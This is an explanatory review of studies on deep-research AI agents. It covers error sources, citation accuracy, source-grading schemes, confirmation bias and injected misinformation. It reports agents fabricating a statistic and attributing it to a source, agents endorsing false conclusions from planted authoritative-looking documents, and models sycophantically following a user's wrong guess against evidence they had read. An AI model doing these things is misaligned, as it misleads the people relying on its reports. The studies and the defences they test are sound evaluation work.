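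*Explore Before Committing* (2026) also labels each failed run by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web, about 78 per cent of failures began with a wrong search direction. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, about 6 per cent did, and more runs failed when the agent put its findings together.

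*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) locates errors within agents' trajectories and finds that retrieval steps are common but seldom contain errors. Steps in which the agent makes a decision or finalizes its answer contain them much more often. This is compatible with the BrowseComp result, because an agent can run 30 searches without an error and still be looking in the wrong place.

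A fault at one step can also cause an error at another. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that rely on search result previews without opening the pages, or repeat a failed query almost unchanged. When the evidence is thin, an agent may fill the gap with text that its sources barely support. A reviewer who counted only unsupported sentences would attribute the error to the writing step, although a better search might have prevented it.

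### Do longer searches make citations worse?

If poor searching leaves gaps, more searching ought to help. Onweller and colleagues tested this by limiting GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls, a tool call being one use of a tool such as a web search. The percentage of citations that supported their claims fell in both models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
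|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The reported average fall of "about 42 per cent" means 42 percentage points, the average of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude. Over the same range, at least 92 per cent of links still opened and led to a page on the right subject.

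The exact size of the fall is uncertain. The results do not include the number of citations behind each percentage, and that number could be small, since 11 good citations out of 14 would give 78.6 per cent. GPT-5.4's scores also fit poorly with the paper's main comparison, where the commercial models averaged between 73 and 211 tool calls and GPT-5.4 scored 48 per cent. In this experiment, it scored only 17 to 37 per cent at 70 calls or more.

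Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. As a model combines more passages, it becomes more likely to confuse them or credit a fact to the wrong page. But more than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, and 10 calls should not return enough text to overwhelm a model of that size.

The agents may also have attempted more ambitious reports. An agent can do little more than restate a page or two with two calls, and restatements are easy to support. Comparisons between cities, combined figures and general conclusions become possible with 50 calls, but they are harder to support from any one page.

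The scoring may make this worse. The judge checks a claim against each of its sources separately. If a report states that "admissions fell in Berlin, Madrid and Milan" and links to one study for each city, no single study supports the whole sentence, so all three citations can fail even though the sentence is right. The scoring also applies a citation to the uncited sentences before it, so the score would drop if longer searches led to longer paragraphs with fewer links.

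The experiment cannot separate these causes, because changing the limit on tool calls can change the amount of text, the length of the report and the kind of claim all at once. Onweller and colleagues changed only that limit, which is good evidence that it affected the score. To test for overload, a researcher could give a model the same few useful pages each time, add more and more irrelevant ones, and ask for the same claims. Judging each claim against all its sources together would show how much of the fall in the score comes from the scoring method.

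### Replacing only the writer

A more direct way to study one step is to replace only that step. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, August 2026) does this for the writing step. Its audit, CLAIMPROBE, splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucinated claims, claims credited to the wrong source, the quality of the citations, and how many of the necessary facts the report includes. Wu found that strong systems could leave out key evidence and misattribute claims without changing their scores on ordinary grading rubrics.

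His replacement writer, CLAIMWRITER, first extracts facts from the sources and keeps each one linked to its origin. It then assigns the facts to an outline based on the question and drafts each section from them. Anthropic's agent instead adds the citations last.

Wu put CLAIMWRITER into three existing research systems and changed nothing else. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the overall quality of the reports stayed largely the same. The share of necessary facts in the reports also rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, which matters because a writer can easily avoid hallucinations by leaving things out.

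The search stayed the same, so the old writers must have introduced many of the errors themselves, even though they had adequate evidence. This fits the AI-Q repair, in which the orchestrator read extracts instead of notes. But Wu's experiment does not isolate the effect of the final text's wording, because CLAIMWRITER also takes over extracting facts, which is a kind of note-taking. CLAIMPROBE also measures roughly what CLAIMWRITER is built to do, since both work with claims linked to sources.

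When a source changes, CLAIMWRITER can also use the links to find the claims that depend on it and revise only those parts. It carried changed facts into the revised report more often than the other methods Wu tested.

An agent can choose good sources and still misreport them. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator attached an invented statistic to a source that could itself have been excellent. Grading the source would not have exposed the error, but comparing the claim with the source's text would have.

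## How should the sources behind a report be graded?

An agent can also report a bad source accurately. Suppose a company that sells cameras for low-emission zones made up the 12 per cent fall in admissions, and the council's report quotes the figure correctly. The link opens and the page supports the sentence, but the sentence is false. Intelligence services grade their sources to guard against this. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the best-known scheme during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it.

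### A letter and a number

In the Admiralty scheme, the grader gives each item a letter for source reliability and a number for information credibility. Source reliability is how far the source can be trusted based on its record and position, regardless of what it says this time. Information credibility is how likely the item is to be true, given the other evidence.

The labels below come from a 1971 US Army manual. The meanings paraphrase a later manual, which the Wikipedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces. The last column comes from an experiment in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), in which 37 US Army captains estimated how likely a report was to be true if it had only that one grade.

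| Grade | Label | Meaning | Average estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubts, and a record of complete reliability | 86 |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts, and a mostly valid record | 73 |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubts, but some valid information in the past | 57 |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts, but some valid information in the past | 36 |
| E | Unreliable | A record of invalid information | 18 |
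| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Too little is known about the source | – |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Logical, fits the other evidence, and independent sources confirm it | 93 |
| 2 | Probably true | Logical and fits the other evidence, but unconfirmed | 79 |
| 3 | Possibly true | Fairly logical, fits some of the other evidence, unconfirmed | 61 |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Possible but not logical, with no other evidence on the subject | 38 |
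| 5 | Improbable | Not logical, and other evidence contradicts it | 21 |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement | – |

F means that the grader does not know how reliable the source is, and 6 means that the grader does not know whether the information is accurate. They are not the worst grades, and an F source may turn out to be excellent.

The grader rates the source and the claim separately because a careful statistics office can publish a typing error and a notorious gossip can be right. If the claim's number also depended on the source's reputation, a reader who combined the two grades would count that reputation twice. Separate grades can also change at different speeds. When other evidence contradicts a claim from a B source, the grader lowers the claim to 5 at once, but one mistake may not be enough to lower the source to C.

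### Three sources for the council's report

Suppose the agent found three web pages about the zone. The first is a bulletin from the national statistics office, which has an excellent record. The bulletin's summary gives a 21 per cent fall in asthma admissions, but its tables and the hospitals' figures both give 12 per cent, so the 21 per cent claim gets A5.

The second is an anonymous blog that reports that the zone opened two months late. The grader knows nothing about the blogger, but the city's official notices and a newspaper's photographs from the time confirm the delay. The claim gets F1, and the council can rely on it.

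The third is a press release in which the camera company says the zone reduced admissions by 12 per cent. The company's earlier releases were accurate about where it had installed cameras but exaggerated their benefits, so it gets a D on health. The figure matches a hospital study, but the company took it from that study, so the match shows only that the company copied it correctly and doesn't justify a 1. If the study is plausible but nobody has repeated it, D3 is reasonable.

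The letter is harder to give to a website than to an informant whom an intelligence service may have dealt with for years. Strictly, a checker who has never seen a website before should give it an F, however professional it looks. The page itself can still offer clues. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five reviewers flagged unsuitable sources in AI answers about Iceland and the European Union. In 77 written comments on web pages, the most common objections were that the outlet was partisan (17), that the page was an opinion piece (16) and that it was a second-hand account of an available primary source (15). A checker can often see these problems without knowing the site's record.

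### Do graders keep the two scales apart?

In practice, the letter and the number usually match. Samet describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half the reports in the exercise had both a letter and a number. Of those that did, 87 per cent had a matching pair (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74 per cent had B2. A grade shared by three in four reports does little to help a reader choose between them.

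*Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) suggests that B2 is popular because it is easy to defend, since it marks the information as valuable without sounding overconfident. But matching grades don't prove that graders copied one grade from the other. Good sources tend to supply true information, so an honest grader's two grades would also agree to some extent.

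Samet tested the question more directly by giving his captains one grade and asking how likely each value of the other was. Ten of the 37 treated the scales as independent, as the manual required, and gave every value the same chance. The other 27 (73 per cent) expected the grades to match, with a C source most often receiving a 3. When he asked whether they could make the two judgements independently, 24 said no.

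Samet thought the manual was wrong to expect the letter and the number to be independent. If the grader knows nothing about a claim except who made it, the best estimate of how likely it is to be true is how often that source has been right. The number can differ from the letter only when there is other evidence, and the checker has none for much of what an agent finds on the web.

In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course also disagreed with their teachers' approved answers, giving a different letter about 15 per cent of the time and a different number about 49 per cent of the time. Using a flow chart to decide did not help.

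### What the grades mean as probabilities

The captains' estimates varied widely around the averages in the table. Estimates for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, and even those for "completely reliable" ranged from 65 to 99 per cent. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, all graded "possibly true", the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent for a reader who takes the grade to mean 80 per cent, and 1 per cent for a reader who takes it to mean 40 per cent.

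The captains agreed much more on how to rank the grades. When Samet asked about 25 combinations of letter and number, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Readers can therefore use the grades to judge which of two claims to trust more, but not how much to trust either.

The number also affected the captains' estimates more than the letter did. Moving from 1 to 5 lowered the estimates by 61 percentage points on average, while moving from A to E lowered them by 28. The captains gave an improbable claim from a completely reliable source (A5) a 38 per cent chance of being true, and a confirmed claim from an unreliable source (E1) a 75 per cent chance.

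Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found a less consistent pattern among 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts. The analysts also rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, but showed no clear preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they favoured the better source in all three comparisons. A requester may therefore get a different answer by asking whether a claim is "trustworthy" than by asking whether it is accurate.

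### Proposed reforms

Samet proposed replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true given all the evidence, including the source's record. The service would still keep that record for its own use, perhaps with separate scores for different subjects, which would suit the camera company. *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence* (Brown and Shuford, 1973) had already argued for numbers, partly because they can be scored. The scores would show whether a grader is calibrated, while a grade like "fairly reliable" can't be scored until readers agree on what it means.

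Samet also warned that graders might not be able to produce accurate numbers, and his experiment did not test whether they could. A single number doesn't show the reasons for a grade. A claim may get 50 per cent because a good source said something surprising or because an unknown source said something plausible. A checker should look for a mistake in the source in the first case and find out who is behind the source in the second.

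Irwin and Mandel argue that rigid, all-purpose scales mask the grader's subjective judgement when they should guide it, and they would replace the scales with flexible guidelines that suit the context. This seems right for web sources, since a hospital study and a press release have different weaknesses. But flexible guidelines make it harder to compare graders, and Samet's captains differed widely even with fixed labels. For a research report, a sensible compromise is to write down who the source is, where it got the claim and what else supports it, and then give a probability.

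### Three reports, or one report three times?

In circular reporting, several reports look independent but go back to one origin, which can make a claim look as if it deserves a 1. Samet asked in his introduction whether "confirmed by other sources" still means greater accuracy than "probably true" if a few sources confirm one another by repeating something highly improbable.

In probability theory, the strength of a report depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A report that would appear 60 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false has a ratio of 3.

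If the council initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the zone reduced admissions, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The council then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent report. To turn the final odds back into a probability, it divides them by one plus the final odds.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.25 | 20 |
| One report | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43 |
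| Two independent reports | 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25 | 69 |
| Three independent reports | 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75 | 87 |
| One report and two copies of it | 0.25 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 0.75 | 43 |

A pure copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the copying site would have repeated the report whether or not it was true. A reader who mistakes two copies for independent reports becomes 87 per cent sure of a claim when they should be only 43 per cent sure. Mistaking more copies for independent reports raises the reader's confidence further, even though it should stay at 43 per cent.

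Many sources fall between these cases. A newspaper might repeat the hospital study but first ask a second hospital for its figures, which adds some new evidence. If the second and third reports each had a ratio of 1.5, the probability would be 63 per cent.

Reports with separate origins are not necessarily independent either. The multiplication is valid only if an error in one report does not make the same error in another more likely. For example, two teams could study different hospitals and both credit the zone with a fall that a mild winter caused.

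### Tracing a claim to its origin

To find out how many origins a claim has, a checker starts with the claim's most specific part, here the 12 per cent figure with the city and the period. On each page that gives the figure, the checker looks for its source, opens that source and repeats the step. The trail should end with whoever counted the admissions or saw the event. The four accounts of the CIA's AI-written report, for example, all lead back to one speech.

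Many pages don't name their source. For these, the checker can search for the exact figure or an unusual phrase and look for the earliest page that has it, using archived copies if a page may have changed. Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence of copying. Two writers who measured the same thing could both arrive at 12 per cent, but if both also misspell a hospital's name or give the same wrong year, one probably copied the other or both copied a third.

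Academic papers also need to be checked for shared data, because two papers by different authors may analyse the same hospital records. Comparing the papers can reveal calculation errors but not errors in the records.

The checker then groups the pages by origin, grades each origin and counts each one once. If several trails end at pages that give no source, a cautious checker treats them as one report until there is evidence that they are independent. Outsiders may be unable to identify an informant such as Curveball, the source of much of the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories, but a checker can often trace a web claim in a few minutes. This tracing is needed even with a complete log of the agent's trajectory, because the log shows which page the agent took a claim from but not where that page got it.

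### What agents do with false documents that look authoritative

An agent has to judge an unfamiliar document partly by its appearance. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far appearances can mislead it. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, they set a false conclusion and checked it by hand against authoritative sources. Their framework, MisKnow-Agent, provided 5,933 documents that supported these conclusions and varied in style and in how authoritative the publisher appeared. The researchers added the documents to the agents' private search results, not to the public web.

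They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. Without the documents, none did. With one document, 54.7 per cent did, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model. With two to five documents, the rate rose only slightly, to between 58 and 61 per cent.

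Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. The table gives the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion when the agents had three documents. The authority rows all use documents written like scientific papers, and the style rows all use publishers that appear to have high authority, so the first and fourth rows show the same condition.

| Apparent authority or style | Open-source agents | Gemini |
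|---|---|---|
| High authority | 61.0 | 54 |
| Medium authority | 57.7 | 46 |
| Low authority | 46.2 | 8 |
| Scientific paper | 61.0 | 54 |
| Blog | 53.0 | 41 |
| News article | 44.0 | 34 |
| Social media post | 37.5 | 28 |

Gemini's agent largely ignored publishers that seemed to have little authority, while the open-source agents still accepted almost half of those publishers' false conclusions. Some preference for authority is sensible because respected institutions are right more often than unknown ones. But the letter in the Admiralty scheme is based on a source's record, and these agents responded to its appearance. Changing only the style from a social media post to a scientific paper raised the open-source agents' adoption rate by 23.5 percentage points.

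Gemini's agent was also more sensitive to repetition. It adopted the false conclusion in 27 per cent of reports when given one document and 54 per cent when given three. Three independent documents should persuade a reader more than one, so the increase alone does not show that the agent made a mistake. It would be wrong to assume the documents were independent without tracing the claim, but the experiment does not show whether the agent tried to trace it. Gemini's agent also received the documents as files alongside its own web search, and may have trusted them more than pages it found itself.

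The timing of the documents mattered more than their appearance. The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 per cent of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2 per cent when they arrived during it, and 85.5 per cent when they arrived just before the writing. This seems to conflict with the anchor effect that Zhan and colleagues suspected, in which early findings crowd out later ones. But when a document arrives just before the writing, the agent does not have to find it or keep it in its notes, and no further search can turn up evidence against it.

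Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including the three inside these agents, had all classified as misleading when asked to check them with a search tool. Because of this selection, the result does not measure how often models detect misleading documents. It does show that a model can recognize a document as misleading when asked to check it, yet rely on the same document when writing a report.

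The researchers tested two defences on DeerFlow: an instruction to treat everything it found as unverified until a primary or independent source confirmed it, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without either defence, 60 to 76 per cent of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The instruction reduced this to between 37 and 57 per cent, and the second agent to between 20 and 58 per cent. With both, the range was 15 to 62 per cent. With Intern-S1-Pro, the combination did worse than either defence alone, possibly because the second agent searched the same results and found the false documents again.

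These rates apply when an agent can access such a document and do not measure how often agents encounter one in ordinary use. Some of the false conclusions also concern methods or findings that do not exist, so an agent may find nothing on the web that explicitly contradicts them.

People might not do much better than models from the text alone. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with convincing but false evidence. Human experts also judged 89.5 per cent of that evidence credible.

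### Can models grade sources?

There is little direct evidence on this. Einarsson and colleagues tested a related skill, how well models choose sources. They had Google's Gemini models search the web to answer 287 questions about Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union, and told them to prefer authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Reviewers still flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35 per cent of the 187 web answers they examined. They flagged about 10 per cent of the 1,088 citations.

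Five students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers, and most answers had only one reviewer, so another group might have flagged different pages. But some of the system's source choices are hard to defend by any standard. It never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in its 287 web answers.

Einarsson and colleagues also tested whether a list of trusted websites in the model's instructions changed which sites it cited. The share of citations to listed sites rose only from 12 to 21 per cent. Unlisted sites can also be good, so this measures how closely the model followed the list more than the quality of its sources. It also doesn't show whether the model misjudged the unlisted sites or judged them correctly and cited them anyway. A source grade is useful only if the agent acts on it when it searches and writes.

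Readers could not have spotted the problem from the writing. The answers with flagged sources addressed the question about as often as the others, and the difference in how well they read was small enough to be due to chance.

Older research on automatic grading has no standard scale and no agreed definition of credibility, according to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 175 papers. Researchers also commonly infer a source's credibility from that of its posts, whereas the Admiralty scheme tries to grade the two separately.

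In a better test, researchers would give a model the past records of several hundred sources and ask it to predict how often each source's next claims will be true. They could then wait for the outcomes and compare the model's predictions with those of experienced human graders.

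## Do agents search for evidence against their hypothesis?

Confirmation bias can affect both what an agent looks for and how it judges what it finds. In biased search, the council's agent never looks for studies that found no change in asthma admissions. In biased interpretation, it finds such a study but dismisses it for its short follow-up, even though the favourable studies had equally short follow-ups. Nickerson (1998) counts both as forms of the bias in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research. He adds that people usually do this unwittingly, whereas a lawyer builds a case for one side on purpose.

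### The 2-4-6 task

The classic experiment on biased search is Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down three more numbers and the reason for choosing them, and Wason said whether the numbers conformed. The student repeated this until he or she felt highly confident, then announced a rule. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

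Many students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. A student who tests this rule only with triples that fit it, such as 8, 10, 12, always gets a yes and never discovers the mistake. Testing 2, 4, 7 would reveal it, because that triple breaks the student's rule and still gets a yes.

Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. The ratio of triples that contradicted a student's stated reasons to triples that fitted them averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried eight triples on average before announcing, against fewer than four for the others, so they may simply have been more patient. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted it more than half the time.

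A triple does not always show why someone chose it. Nickerson relays Wetherick's objection that a student who tries 3, 5, 7 may want to confirm "goes up by two" or to eliminate "even numbers". Similarly, an agent that searches for "Berlin low-emission zone asthma" might be looking for support for its hypothesis or testing it fairly.

### When it makes sense to test positive cases

Wason's students mostly tested cases they expected to fit their guesses. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) calls this a positive test strategy and argues that it is often sensible. It failed in the 2-4-6 task because the real rule was broader than the students' guesses. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who believed "goes up by two" could have discovered the mistake with a positive test such as 1, 3, 5.

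Positive tests also work well when the thing to explain is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cities had a large fall in asthma admissions, that 100 cities have a low-emission zone, and that the hypothesis says these are the same cities. In fact only 60 of the zone cities had a fall. The other 40 falls occurred among the 900 cities without a zone. An agent that picks a zone city at random finds a counterexample 40 per cent of the time, while one that picks a city without a zone finds one 4.4 per cent of the time. If the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have the property, and p is the share that have it, Klayman and Ha's general result is:

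Chance of a counterexample from a positive test = chance from a negative test × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is 0.1, so the positive test is nine times as likely to find a counterexample.

An agent that looks only at cities with low-emission zones is therefore not necessarily biased, as long as it reports whatever it finds there. A query such as "low-emission zone health benefits" is worse because it selects for both the zone and a good outcome, so it returns little that could count against the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha argue that a tester should look where the hypothesis is most likely to fail, which may be inside or outside the group it describes.

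### Language models on Wason's task

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., April 2026) reports how 11 configurations of models from 2024 and 2025 performed on a larger version of Wason's task. Six wrote out their reasoning before answering: Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and three sizes of Qwen3. The other five were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the same Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off.

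Each of the 80 games began with a triple that fitted four plausible rules, including the hidden one. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent of games (Qwen3-8B without reasoning) to 73 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Every model tested more triples that fitted its guess than triples that did not, with between 0.14 and 0.72 non-fitting triples for each fitting one.

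Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but other abilities also matter. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A low ratio is also not always a fault, because some of the hidden rules, such as "all the numbers end in 1", are narrow enough for a positive test to expose a wrong guess.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. The first was an instruction to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The second was a request for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, which gives the model a reason to test both kinds. They report that the prompts raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent, but those figures match the averages for only the six reasoning configurations. For the other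 five, the opposites prompt raised the average from 19 to 25 per cent and the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13.

Training can also instil the habit. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the opposites prompt, and it then did better even without the prompt. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the trained model found the right answer within five retries 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the original. The gain for Qwen3-32B was small and could be due to chance.

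### A wrong guess in the request

In Wason's task the feedback is always true, so the player has no conflicting sources to weigh. A research agent has to find documents, choose which to open and decide which to believe. In a November 2026 study from Amazon Web Services, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu recorded each of these steps.

They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question, a known answer and 19 to 29 documents. Because the names are invented, a model cannot answer from memory. The program that wrote the documents also labelled each one with the answer it supports, so no judge had to decide what counted as contrary evidence. The agents could search by keyword, which returned up to three results, and open one document at a time. The ten models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna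 and GPT-5.6 Sol; and Qwen3-Next, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5.

Xiao and Yu asked an agent questions on which the sources disagree, such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time support the right author, and three later documents name someone else. Xiao and Yu first asked each question plainly. They then asked it again as a user who believed the wrong answer, but was not sure and asked the agent to check. The agent could make up to eight tool calls.

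The first three columns below show how much the wrong guess reduced three measures, in percentage points: accuracy, the share of runs in which the agent retrieved at least one document supporting the right author, and the share in which it opened one. A minus sign means an increase. The last column covers only the runs in which the agent opened such a document, and shows the percentage in which it still gave the guessed answer.

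| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in retrieving | Fall in opening | Followed the guess after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
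| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each row is based on about 200 worlds. Xiao and Yu left out Fable 5 because it returned too many empty responses. They detected no harm for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The results for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than five points in either direction, and Sonnet 5's results narrowly missed that standard.

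### Not retrieved, not opened, not heeded

When the request included a wrong guess, GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed to retrieve the contrary evidence. Its searches brought up a document for the right author in 20.5 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent without a guess. The share of its queries that contained the guessed name rose from 14 to 79 per cent. A keyword search ranks documents by the words in the query, so a query with the wrong name brings up documents about the wrong person. The experiment cannot show whether Luna favoured the guess or just copied words from the request. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem, but in the 66 runs where it opened a document for the right author, it never followed the guess.

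Qwen3-Next often retrieved the contrary evidence but did not open it. With the wrong guess, its searches returned a document for the right author in 66 per cent of runs, but it opened one in only 25.5 per cent. Without the guess, it opened one in 58 per cent. It may still have learned something from the search results, since their titles and short previews can show which person a document names.

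GLM-5 opened the contrary evidence almost as often as before but disregarded it more often. Among runs in which it opened a document for the right author, the share that ended with the wrong name rose from 1 to 25 per cent. These figures are rough, because the test can also count a wrong answer that only mentions the guessed name. Still, GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21 points while its searching hardly changed, so a reader who checked only which pages it opened would have found nothing wrong.

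This behavior may not be confirmation bias in the strict sense, because the hypothesis came from the user. The agent may rely on the guess because the user seems to know something, or it may agree just to please the user, which would be sycophancy. Some reliance is reasonable, since correct guesses raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna.

Xiao and Yu also told the agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6 and +9.5 points, and the only effect they detected was an improvement for GLM-5. But a model asked about an invented book is unlikely to guess the particular wrong name that the documents support, so its own hypothesis was less likely to mislead it than the user's.

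### Result order and dead ends

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu had the agent's first search return one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. They varied only whether the document supporting the right or the wrong answer came first. Putting the wrong one first raised the share of runs that adopted the wrong answer by between 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) and 66 percentage points (MiniMax). They detected an effect in every model except Fable 5, where missing responses made it unclear whether the order raised or lowered that share.

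Opus 5, which had resisted the wrong guess, moved by 26 points. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but did in 43 per cent of the other 142. Apparently, an agent can judge evidence well after reading it but still stop reading too early.

Xiao and Yu detected an effect of order only in Qwen3-Next when they gave the models all the evidence at once instead of having them search. They suggest that agents are more sensitive to order when they have to search. However, the complete evidence favoured the right answer by three documents to two, whereas the first page of search results had one document on each side. Since the agents could make only three tool calls, order may have served as a tie-breaker when they searched.

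In a third experiment, Xiao and Yu tested whether agents would abandon a dead end. Answering each question required linking four documents, for example by finding who curated an event and then which organization that person founded. Some agents started with ten made-up search steps along a trail that led nowhere, and others with ten irrelevant steps of similar length. Xiao and Yu checked whether each agent ever switched to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in 87 per cent of runs after the irrelevant steps and 23.5 per cent after the dead end. Seven other models switched between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead end, and MiniMax showed no effect. The experiment did not include Fable 5.

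People sometimes persist with a failing plan because they have invested in it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. The agents' similar behavior probably had a different cause, since describing the earlier steps as another assistant's notes rather than the agent's own work made no detectable difference. The experiment does support Zhan and colleagues' suspicion that early findings crowd out later ones, because an agent on a dead end has not yet found what it needs.

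### Does it help to ask for contrary evidence?

Xiao and Yu tested two extra instructions on six models, again with the wrong guess in the request. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the percentage-point changes compared with no extra instruction. "Opening" is the share of runs in which the agent opened a document for the right answer.

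| Model | Seek contrary evidence: opening | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opening | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

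Telling agents to seek contrary evidence recovered nearly all of the accuracy that Sol had lost, apparently by improving its searches. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points while opening hardly any more contrary documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened more contrary documents but became less accurate. Nobody knows why, but one possible reason is that the instruction also applies when the leading hypothesis is correct. An agent that has found the right author will then look for reasons to doubt that answer, and these worlds contain three documents that provide them.

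Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and six models are too few to show which instruction works best for which fault. A requester who adds such an instruction should check how it affects their model's answers.

### Why counting opposing sources does not measure fairness

The number of sources that disagree with a report's conclusion is an unreliable measure of the report's balance. GLM-5 would do well on this measure when the request contained the wrong guess, and MiniMax's score would improve as its answers got worse. DeepTRACE's test of one-sidedness has the same weakness, because an answer can pass with one sentence on the other side. A report can also give opposing sources too much weight. If nine out of ten sound studies found that zones reduced admissions, a report with five sources on each side would misrepresent the evidence.

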